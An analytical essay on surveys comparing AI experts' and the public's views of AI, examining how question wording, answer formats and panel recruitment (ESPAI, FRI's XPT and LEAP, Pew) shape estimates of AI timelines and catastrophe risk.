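How much these differences matter depends on what the comparison is for. If the aim is to describe how the views of people who work on AI differ from everyone else's, the unadjusted gap is the right measure, because the experts' sex and ethnicity are part of how the two groups differ. Showing that knowing more about AI makes people less worried would require ruling out these differences as the cause, which none of these surveys can do.

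### Gaps that recur

Experts rated AI more positively overall than the public did in Pew's survey, the German study and the UCL survey of researchers. The direction of the gap is well established because it held across different definitions of an expert and the publics of three countries. The data date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap's present size is not well established.

The gap is small or reversed for AI misuse and false information. Pew's experts were slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information, and UCL's researchers selected misinformation more often than the British public did. The German experts thought it more likely than the public did that criminals would misuse AI (91 against 68), and rated the prospect more negatively.

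Medicine is a less convincing example of agreement. Brauner and colleagues list medical diagnosis among the topics on which the groups converge, because both rated it positively. But the experts' average value was 61 and the public's was 16, a gap almost three times the average for all scenarios. Pew found a similar divide, as 84% of experts but only 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care.

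There is much less evidence on loss of control and extinction. The German public thought it fairly likely that people would lose control of AI within ten years, with an average rating of 18, while the experts' average was −24. For AI destroying humanity, the averages were −20 for the public and −76 for the experts. Pew found a gap in the same direction on "major harm to humans", but that phrase could cover anything from mass unemployment to human extinction. Neither study asked anyone for a probability.

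## Experiments that change the wording or the answer format

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's mean probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI's researchers. Nobody can work out how much of the difference came from giving the audience ranges to choose from instead of letting them type a number, because everyone in the audience got the ranges.

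The organisers could have found out whether the answer format mattered by giving a random half of the audience a blank box instead of the bands. A survey normally records each person's answer to only one format, so it can't show how the same person would have answered the other. With random assignment, the two halves should differ only by chance in everything else, such as how worried they are or why they came. Any difference in their answers too large to be chance must then come from the format, and this is called the instrument effect. Because each person sees only one format, nobody can adjust a second answer to fit the first.

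Luck can still hide a modest effect. Suppose a pollster splits 1,000 people into halves of 500, and about half of each group choose the worried answer. The margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062

or about 6 percentage points, so the poll could easily miss a wording effect of 3 points. Nor can a split-ballot experiment show which version is closer to what people believe.

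### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has included such experiments in ESPAI since 2016. The largest effect comes from asking in two ways when machines will outperform people at everything. In 2023, 1,714 researchers forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which ESPAI defines by machines' ability at every *task*. Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every *occupation*. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

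*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 forecasts are now three years old, so the difference between the columns is more useful than the dates. That difference is more than five times the 13-year shift in the forecast for every task between 2022 and 2023. The forecasts for the two questions are much closer at the 10% level, at 2027 and 2037.

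In all three surveys, the researchers also put the dates in the wrong order, with full automation becoming feasible decades after high-level machine intelligence. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

This counts as an instrument effect only if the two questions measure the same construct. The definitions are evidence that they do, since they share most of their wording and all of their exclusions. But "occupation" may bring to mind things that "task" doesn't, such as taking responsibility for a patient or getting a whole workplace to run without people. Some respondents may also have pictured companies actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction about feasibility. In that case, the two groups were forecasting different events.

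Besides changing the noun, AI Impacts told only the first group to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain some of the delay, but it could explain all 69 years only if researchers thought a major disruption was quite likely.

The preceding questions are a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, the second group forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such an occupation will probably give a later date than someone who is asked about "every task" straight away. Specific details may also have influenced answers to ESPAI's extinction questions, since the version that named a mechanism had the higher median.

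AI Impacts could separate these explanations by asking some researchers about every task after the list of occupations, and others about every occupation without the list. The only evidence so far for choosing between them comes from another question, which asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation. This evidence is weak because a researcher's own area is an easier target than all human work.

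Anyone comparing experts with the public has to choose between the expert question about tasks and the one about occupations. If a poll put the public's median date for AI being able to do "everybody's job" at 2080, that would be 33 years later than the experts' 2023 forecast for tasks (2047) but 36 years earlier than their forecast for occupations (2116). The poll's wording is closer to the occupations question, but a journalist would be more likely to have heard of the tasks question.

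### Naming the year or naming the probability

ESPAI's other timing experiment changes less, so it is easier to interpret. Half of the researchers got future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each one. The other half got the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until the chance of AI having reached the milestone would equal each one. Both groups got the same milestone with the same definition.

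Researchers asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence within fixed numbers of years gave forecasts that reached 50% after 34 years (2057). Those asked how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities put the 50% point at 17 years (2040). The commonly cited 2047 estimate combines the two groups. The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. One plausible reason is that a list ending at 50 years makes a long wait look reasonable, while the question "how many years?" doesn't suggest a timescale.

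Answers to a public survey that asks only "how many years?" should therefore be compared with the researchers' 17 years. Using the combined figure of 24 would introduce a seven-year difference that comes from how the question was asked.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment on both groups. This is rare, and it provides all four numbers needed for a full comparison. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel. The question calls for the same kind of uncertain long-range forecast as questions about AI risk, though it isn't about risk itself.

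| Question | Researchers' median | Public's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that such a system exists now | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in people's median forecasts between the two formats or between the two groups. So the effect in ESPAI doesn't always occur when a survey switches between asking for years and asking for probabilities.

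The test compares the middle of people's forecasts, though, and the formats give different results at the far end. Members of the public who were given fixed dates gave a median probability of 60% by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities reached 90% by 2075. Much of this difference is probably because people asked for years couldn't answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have produced earlier dates.

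In a separate question, the public's median probability that AI will *never* have subjective experience was 25%, and the researchers' median was 10%. Anyone who puts "never" above 10% can't honestly name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, so at least half of the public and up to half of the researchers had no truthful answer.

The gap between the public and researchers depended more on the kind of judgement requested than on the answer format. The two groups made similar forecasts, but 41% of the public and 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience.

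### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

A far larger effect appeared in a survey of the public about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Experts debated the chances of global disasters with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Alongside the tournament, FRI asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. Williams notes that these graduates were largely from the United Kingdom and the United States.

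When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that FRI then went back to the same people and showed them some events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). When the graduates then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance", their median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

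Dividing the first answers by the second gives the size of the change:

Any cause: 0.05 ÷ (1/15,000,000) = 750,000

AI: 0.02 ÷ (1/30,000,000) = 600,000

These ratios can fairly be compared with the gap between experts and the public, because the tournament's experts estimated the probability of the same outcome by the same date. Their final median for extinction from AI was 3%, or 1.5 times the public's first answer. Changing how the question was asked lowered the public's answer by a factor of 600,000. Someone who compared the experts' 3% with the public's second answer would conclude that experts think the risk is 900,000 times as high as the public does.

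The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because FRI changed two features at once:

| | No examples | Examples with known probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | 5% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Only two of the four combinations of examples and answer format were tested, so the difference in answers could have come from the examples alone, the format alone, or an effect that required both. Asking the same people again was a third change. When a researcher repeats a question and adds a list of very unlikely events, some people will take it as a hint that their first answer was too high. Randomly assigning each person to one version would have avoided this, since everyone would have answered only once.

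Karger recognised that the examples might be anchoring people's answers, pulling them towards the numbers shown. Both medians in the main follow-up were within a factor of three of the probability in the newborn president example. When FRI removed the rarest examples in a further follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They, at least, seem to have meant that the outcome was as unlikely as anything they were shown.

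The "1 in X" format may also affect the answers. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) describe earlier findings that people judge a risk to be higher when they read it as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000". If small odds feel large in this format, someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" has to write a bigger X. But that research compared two ways of writing odds and didn't test percentages. Its participants also read the numbers, whereas FRI's respondents had to supply their own.

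Percentages have the opposite problem, because people who think in whole numbers have almost no options below 1%. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a *New York Times* journalist asked her for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%.

The public's answers vary even among surveys that ask for a percentage. The 15% median that Rethink Priorities estimated for extinction from AI is more than seven times the 2% in FRI's survey. Rethink Priorities' sample represented US adults, while FRI's was made up of graduates, so the gap could come from the people, the questionnaire or both.

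### Whether the experts' 5% has the same problem

If graduates can answer 5% and then 1 in 15 million, AI researchers who answer 5% in ESPAI may also mean something far smaller. Katja Grace addresses this worry in AI Impacts' FAQ and thinks it's unlikely to be a big issue.

Grace points out that the effect is extreme and that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed it only once. Even if it were common, the lower answers might not be more reliable. The same applies to the graduates, since an answer copied from the bottom of a list is no better a measure of belief than a round percentage.

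She also argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. It's hard to see why they would write 5%. She is right that rounding can't explain so large a difference, but some of FRI's graduates seem to have given answers that far apart. At most half of them can have answered below 5% the first time, and at least half must have answered 1 in 15 million or less the second time. So unless everyone who first answered below 5% fell that far, or many people dropped out between the rounds, some of those who began at 5% or more ended at 1 in 15 million or less.

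Grace's argument from the other answers is stronger. On ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% of researchers answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if they were also trying to express minuscule numbers. The mean depends mostly on these larger answers. If all 53% who answered below 10% meant zero, the mean would fall by at most 5.3 points, from 16.2% to about 11%. The 5% median is more fragile because it depends on a modest number of people who answered just below 10%.

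Her last argument is that people who think more about AI risk should come across other unlikely events and lower their estimates, yet researchers who had thought about the subject "a lot" gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. But people who already believe the risk is high have more reason to think about it, which could offset any drop in the estimates.

In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee, speaking personally, suggested that XPT participants would be less susceptible to the effect than the public. They reasoned that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible for the XPT, but it applies less to ESPAI, where many respondents had barely thought about the subject. The effect could also be thousands of times weaker among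 researchers and still matter. If the new format cut their median by a factor of 100, 5% would become 1 in 2,000.

AI Impacts could test this by giving each of the four combinations in the table above to a random quarter of its next sample. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI had not yet tried the "1 in X" version on experts or superforecasters. No replication with any group appears to have been published since then.

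### Formats tested on known risks

FRI's later work uses events whose probabilities are already known, such as being killed by lightning, because nobody can check an estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that asks people for low probabilities in different ways and compares the accuracy of their answers. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some methods work better than others, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. FRI doesn't seem to have published the final results.

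Karger tried a version of the method on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, but here an example of a rare event made the estimate at least 14 times higher and more accurate, so examples don't always lower answers.

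This suggests varying the examples as well as the format. Readers of FRI's announcement proposed showing the same rare events as percentages, so that the lightning example becomes 0.0003%, and using the "1 in X" format with more common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. A commenter on FRI's research plan, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggested dropping the examples and having respondents first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This method doesn't rely on what people know about lightning, but the ranges could become anchors themselves.

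### The name of the technology and the answers on offer

Langer and colleagues showed in 2022 that calling a decision-making system an "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or a "computer program" can change how complex people think it is and how much they trust it. They did this before the launch of ChatGPT, and "AI" probably brings different products to mind now. They also measured impressions of particular systems, not worry about AI as a whole. Pew's change of wording after 2021 can't replace an experiment, because it came between surveys, and a real shift in opinion could have cancelled out its effect.

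The comparison of Gallup's and Quinnipiac's polls has a similar weakness, because the polls differed in more than the middle answer. A pollster could isolate the effect of the middle answer by offering it to a random half of one sample, and could test "not sure" in the same way.

To find out how much of its 39-point gap on AI's impact depends on the middle answer, Pew would have to remove that answer for a random half of the experts and a random half of the public. The experiments on timing and extinction can't replace that test. Their effects are in years or in ratios of probabilities, while Pew's gap is a difference between shares of people, so a 69-year wording effect can't be compared in size with it.

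## Forecasting panels that include the public

Attitudes and probabilities are easier to compare when the same people give both. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has collected both from experts, superforecasters and members of the public, in a roughly monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). As in the attitude surveys, the public members are less positive about AI than the experts, but they give a much lower probability than the experts do that AI will cause a disaster.

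### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the panel for its first three surveys, or "waves".

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 339 | 60 | About 1,400 |
| Where the institute found them | Lists of prominent people in four fields, plus referrals | A company that keeps a list of highly accurate forecasters | Mostly keen participants in its own earlier studies |
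| Pay per survey | $166.67 | $83.33 | $8 |
| Median time spent | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Weighted to match | The people first invited | Not weighted | The US population |

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers were likely to consult. The experts it recruited were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. ESPAI's rule, which admits anyone with a recent paper at a leading venue, would exclude most of the economists and policy researchers.

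The panel's lists had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people, or about 7%, completed at least one survey. The other 59 experts presumably came through referrals and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those first invited but 28% of those who answered, while employees of the top AI labs fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances and found that this made little difference. They could not weight for how worried people were before they were invited.

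The public sample is an opt-in panel from CloudResearch Connect, a website where people sign up for paid research. The institute invited about 2,600 people, most of whom had already stuck with demanding projects lasting several weeks, so the panel is unusually diligent. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers by age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and party.

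### Questions with a right answer

Most LEAP questions include rules for deciding later what happened. In the ninth wave, for example, panelists estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, on 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count because the models were already out. Without the rule about initial release, two forecasters who disagreed could both have said they were right.

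Clear rules also let the institute reward accuracy. LEAP ties prizes to proper scoring rules, which are designed so that people do best by reporting what they believe. The best-known one penalises a forecast by the square of its error. If somebody believes an event has a 30% chance and reports the probability q, the expected penalty is

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q²

Reporting 30% gives 0.21, the lowest possible value. Reporting 0% gives 0.30, and reporting 50% gives 0.25.

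Prizes for accuracy work only if the outcome eventually becomes known, and a forecast for 2050 can't be scored in time to pay a prize from a project planned to last three years. Murphy and colleagues suggest using short-run accuracy as a guide to whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence from 38 questions in its earlier tournament, the XPT, that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but they were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. That gap is a reason to give the public's forecasts less weight, though accuracy over three years may not carry over to disasters decades away.

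### The question Pew asked, with a smaller gap

Murphy and colleagues contrast LEAP with Pew's survey, which asked for opinions about the next 20 years without defining measurable outcomes. LEAP included a similar opinion question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the share who expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center (2025) had combined the same two answers.

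| | Experts | Public | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, August–October 2024 | 56% | 17% | 39 points |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | 57.5% | 42.0% | 15.5 points |

The experts' figures are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the public, whose figure is 25 points higher in LEAP.

The Pew and LEAP questions match in subject, country, period and the two positive answers. The institute's summary doesn't give LEAP's full question or its other answer options, and those could matter a lot. In Pew's survey, 33% of the public chose "equally positive and negative" and 16% weren't sure. If LEAP offered neither option, and about half of those people chose a positive answer instead, the public's figure would rise from 17% to about 42%, which is what LEAP found.

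But leaving out the middle and "not sure" options should have raised the experts' figure too. Among Pew's experts, 29% chose one of those options, so moving half of them to a positive answer would raise the experts' figure to about 70%, compared with 57.5% for LEAP's experts. The missing options can therefore explain the public's result only if LEAP's experts are also about 13 points less positive than Pew's would have been without those options. That is possible, since LEAP includes more economists and policy researchers, but it requires two differences that happen to cancel out.

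The difference in dates is a much weaker explanation. It would require Americans to have become far more positive about AI between 2024 and 2026, and the other polls show no such change. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more excited than concerned was 11% in 2024 and 9% in June 2026. In Annenberg's survey of a random sample, which began within weeks of LEAP's eighth wave, 18% expected AI's impact on the US over ten years to be positive.

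Repeated participation could have changed people's views. Someone who has answered several LEAP surveys has read background material on AI, looked at charts of past trends and written out reasons for their forecasts, which may have made them more like the experts. People who found the subject unpleasant may also have dropped out. The institute can partly check for these effects with another question, which asks panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where 7 is something like the credit card and 8 is something like electricity. Among members of the public who answered in both the first and eighth waves, the average went from 7.18 to 7.25, so nine months on the panel hardly changed how important they expected AI to be. It could still have changed how much they liked AI, and the check leaves out anyone who quit.

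That makes recruitment the most likely explanation. People who do paid studies online are comfortable with computers, and those who enjoy long forecasting projects probably find technology more interesting than most people do. Demographic weighting doesn't remove these differences. In Pew's survey, the most positive group, English-speaking Asian adults, reached only 31%, so reweighting Pew's respondents by ethnicity could not have produced 42%.

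I suspect recruitment accounts for most of the 25 points and the answer options for some of the rest. Either way, LEAP's 42% is a poor estimate of what Americans think. It also shows how much of a gap between experts and "the public" can depend on who represents the public, even when the question is nearly the same.

The gap also varied by topic within LEAP. Among experts, 72.7% said AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. Nearly the same shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) said it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Fewer superforecasters (50.9%) expected that harm to relationships, and they were the most positive group about AI overall, at 69.8%.

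### A disaster that the public thinks less likely

A few weeks later, in the ninth wave, LEAP asked for the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

The group that was least positive about AI gave the lowest probability of disaster, and the group that was most positive gave the highest. These answers can be consistent because attitudes to AI also reflect its expected benefits, which the question about disaster leaves out. A superforecaster who expects AI to crash a power grid at some point in 24 years, with fatal results, can still rate its overall impact as positive if they expect cures for diseases and higher incomes to outweigh the deaths.

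The public's attitudes also seem to come more from seeing few benefits than from expecting enormous harm. In the German study, lower perceived benefit explained about three-quarters of the public's more negative overall rating. Pew's widest gap between experts and the public on what AI will do was also about a benefit, higher productivity. Someone can dislike AI as an overhyped nuisance without believing it will ever be powerful or widespread enough to kill 50 people.

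The answers to LEAP's other questions fit this explanation. In the first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The public gave AI a 43% chance of being at least as important as electricity by 2040. Experts gave it a 63% chance in the first wave and 70% by the eighth.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose everybody agrees that the disaster has a 75% chance if AI becomes as important as electricity, and a 25% chance if it doesn't. Then

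Experts: 0.70 × 75% + 0.30 × 25% = 60%

Public: 0.43 × 75% + 0.57 × 25% = 46.5%

The two groups would differ by 13.5 points, half the actual gap of 27, even if they agreed on how dangerous a given level of AI is. The 75% and 25% are invented, and values closer together would explain less of the gap. Lower expectations of AI probably don't explain all of it, because even under these generous assumptions the public's answer should have been well above 35%.

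Part of the rest may come from what people picture. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, none of which requires an AI that turns on humanity. The two thresholds are also very different. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, whereas $100 billion is almost five times all the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Someone who focuses on the money will think the event much less likely than someone who focuses on the deaths.

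The public can be more pessimistic than experts about probabilities as well as in its attitudes. When Pew asked how likely AI was to cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years, 35% of the public and 20% of experts said it was extremely or very likely, whereas LEAP's experts gave higher estimates than its public. (Pew's 35% is a share of people, so its match with LEAP's 35% median is a coincidence.) Pew left "major harm" undefined and offered phrases as answers, while LEAP gave a threshold and asked for a number. The samples also differed. If LEAP's public is friendlier to AI than most Americans, a random sample might well have given a median above 35%.

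However, recruitment can't explain the reversal within LEAP, because the same pool of people gave both answers. Members of the public were less positive than the experts in the eighth wave, but in the ninth they gave this kind of disaster a lower probability than the experts did, which may mean they were less worried about it.

Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the disaster, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. The superforecasters therefore thought the disaster about as likely in the next nine years as the public did in the next 24.

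### Catastrophes and the speed of progress

Panelists in the ninth wave also answered a question about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered separately for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

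| Experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, but the estimates are so small that the ratio depends on whether a respondent enters 0.08% or 0.2%.

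Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters, which experts consider more likely than not, to come first and frighten governments into action that would help prevent the worst ones.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some panelists objected to separating AI risk from other risks because they expected AI to play a part in almost any future war or pandemic. In their view, a high share for AI reflects how widely people will use it as much as how dangerous it is.

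The institute's summary gives the public's answer on the smaller disaster, but for the catastrophe it gives only the experts' medians, so readers can't tell whether the reversal holds there too. The public's percentages for such a rare event would be hard to interpret anyway, because the graduates' answers fell so far when the institute changed the format in its 2022 survey.

The conditional answers have another limitation. Neither 2% nor 10% is what experts think the risk is, since nobody knows yet how fast progress will be. To get one overall figure for 2100, a reader would need the probability of each scenario:

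Overall risk = P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 10%

Here m is the risk with moderate progress. The experts in LEAP were not asked for those probabilities, although the institute's November 2025 announcement of LEAP seemed to report them. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

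Respondents read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, when that date came, choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid progress". The institute reported this as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid.

Yarrow Bouchard, who caught the mistake, used an election example to explain it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning. With a lead that size, the chance might be 90%.

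The blogger titotal then worked through the error in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. The survey had asked for the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" progress. The report's main text described the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote described them as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid".

These three questions have different correct answers even for one person with fixed beliefs. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert is 90% sure that most of the panel will say so. If it doesn't, the expert still sees a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid". The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

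0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

This is 13 points higher than the expert's probability of rapid progress, because when rapid progress is unlikely, the panel has many more ways to be wrongly enthusiastic than wrongly gloomy. The result doesn't depend on a bias towards "rapid". If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong either way, the answer is 28%.

For the share of panelists, titotal imagines a panel of 57. In the example, about 90% of them (51 people) choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and about 20% (11 people) do if it isn't. The expert doesn't know which of the two will happen, and the best single number to write down depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the squared error, the best answer is the weighted average:

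0.23 × 51 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 people, or 35% of the panel

If the penalty is the absolute error, the best answer is the more likely of the two outcomes, 11 people, or about 20%. (The post gives the two counts as 49 and 13, but its results follow from 51 and 11.) LEAP instead uses the squared error.

| What the survey could have asked | Best answer from the same expert |
| --- | --- |
| Probability that progress will be rapid | 23% |
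| Probability that the panel will choose "rapid" | 36% |
| Share of panelists choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 35% |
| Share of panelists choosing "rapid", scored by size of error | 20% |

The published figure is hard to use because one answer can reflect different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress. On the same assumptions, an expert who reasoned perfectly and answered 23% to LEAP's actual question would put that chance at only about 4%, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% ≈ 23%. With the unbiased panel, in which 10% of members choose wrongly either way, the expert would put it at about 16%. An expert who misread the question and gave a probability would believe the chance was 23%.

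Many respondents probably misread the question. The scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. The institute's own report had confused the versions, so the same mistake is understandable in someone paid $8 to fill in a survey.

The institute asked indirectly because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score. A vote by the panel produces a number that the institute can use to check and reward forecasts. Ezra Karger also argued that the panel's judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's. Even if one panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, their forecast of the other panelists' answers is still useful.

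titotal accepts that some questions have to be scoreable, but replies that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from Bob's view of the panel. A panelist might predict that half the panel will choose "rapid" because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they think the panel will answer at random. titotal would ask for the probability directly and add a question about the panel that the institute can score. This seems clearly better to me, since the direct question costs one extra line and is the one most readers care about.

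Karger also argued that the error does not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agrees that the rest of the report stands. But the 23% was an obvious figure to quote, because few of the report's 18 questions dealt with AI progress as a whole.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". A copy of the announcement on LessWrong, another forum, still says "23% chance". The corrected description doesn't show how respondents understood the question when they answered it.

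Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that starting the scale so high might push all the answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagreed that much about the present, their votes in 2030 may depend on how they read the scenarios as well as on what AI can do.

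A milder version of the problem appeared in the eighth wave. LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts' median was 80%. This time the question did ask for a probability, and it defined the technology in some detail. But the Forecasting Research Institute headed the result "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", which again leaves out the panel, and added a median forecast of 2050. That date applies only if the panel does eventually agree. The experts' numbers therefore imply about a 40% chance that the panel will agree by 2050 (half of 80%), rising to 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

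## Whether experts and the public read the same question alike

Some of LEAP's respondents misread a question that came with three and a half pages of explanation. Most poll questions are a sentence long and leave people to decide what "AI" covers and what counts as a risk. If experts and the public decide differently, they are answering different questions even when the wording is the same.

### What "AI" brings to mind

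In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults to name the first kind of AI they think of. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Another 4% named the internet or technology in general, and 3% search engines. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026) asked for a "type of artificial intelligence", yet 4% gave a negative opinion of AI. The remaining 39% gave rarer answers or none.

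Fewer than a third of Americans share even the most common picture of AI. But people's first association with AI isn't always what they have in mind later, when a pollster asks about its impact over 20 years. This Pew survey also had no expert sample, so it can't show whether experts picture something else.

Other studies also found that people describe AI in different ways. *From tools to thieves* (2025) sorted people's metaphors for AI into 20 groups. The two largest groups, which compared AI to a tool such as a calculator and to a reasoning brain, each made up 10%. About 1% compared AI to a god. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) found that Americans who know more about AI preferred to define it with adjectives like "artificial" and "fast", while those who know less preferred "smart" and "intelligent". This hints that the two groups understand "AI" differently, though people can use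 different adjectives for the same thing.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) raises the possibility that people who worry about AI making decisions are imagining an autonomous general intelligence rather than the statistical models that organisations mostly use. Some surely are, but Pew's figure of 8% for robots and science fiction suggests that they are a minority, at least judging by people's first associations with AI.

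The most direct evidence on how people's interpretation of a question affects their answers comes from an October 2025 survey by the research firm Second Raven, which asked 500 US adults whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others had pictured fitness trackers, search algorithms or medical tools.

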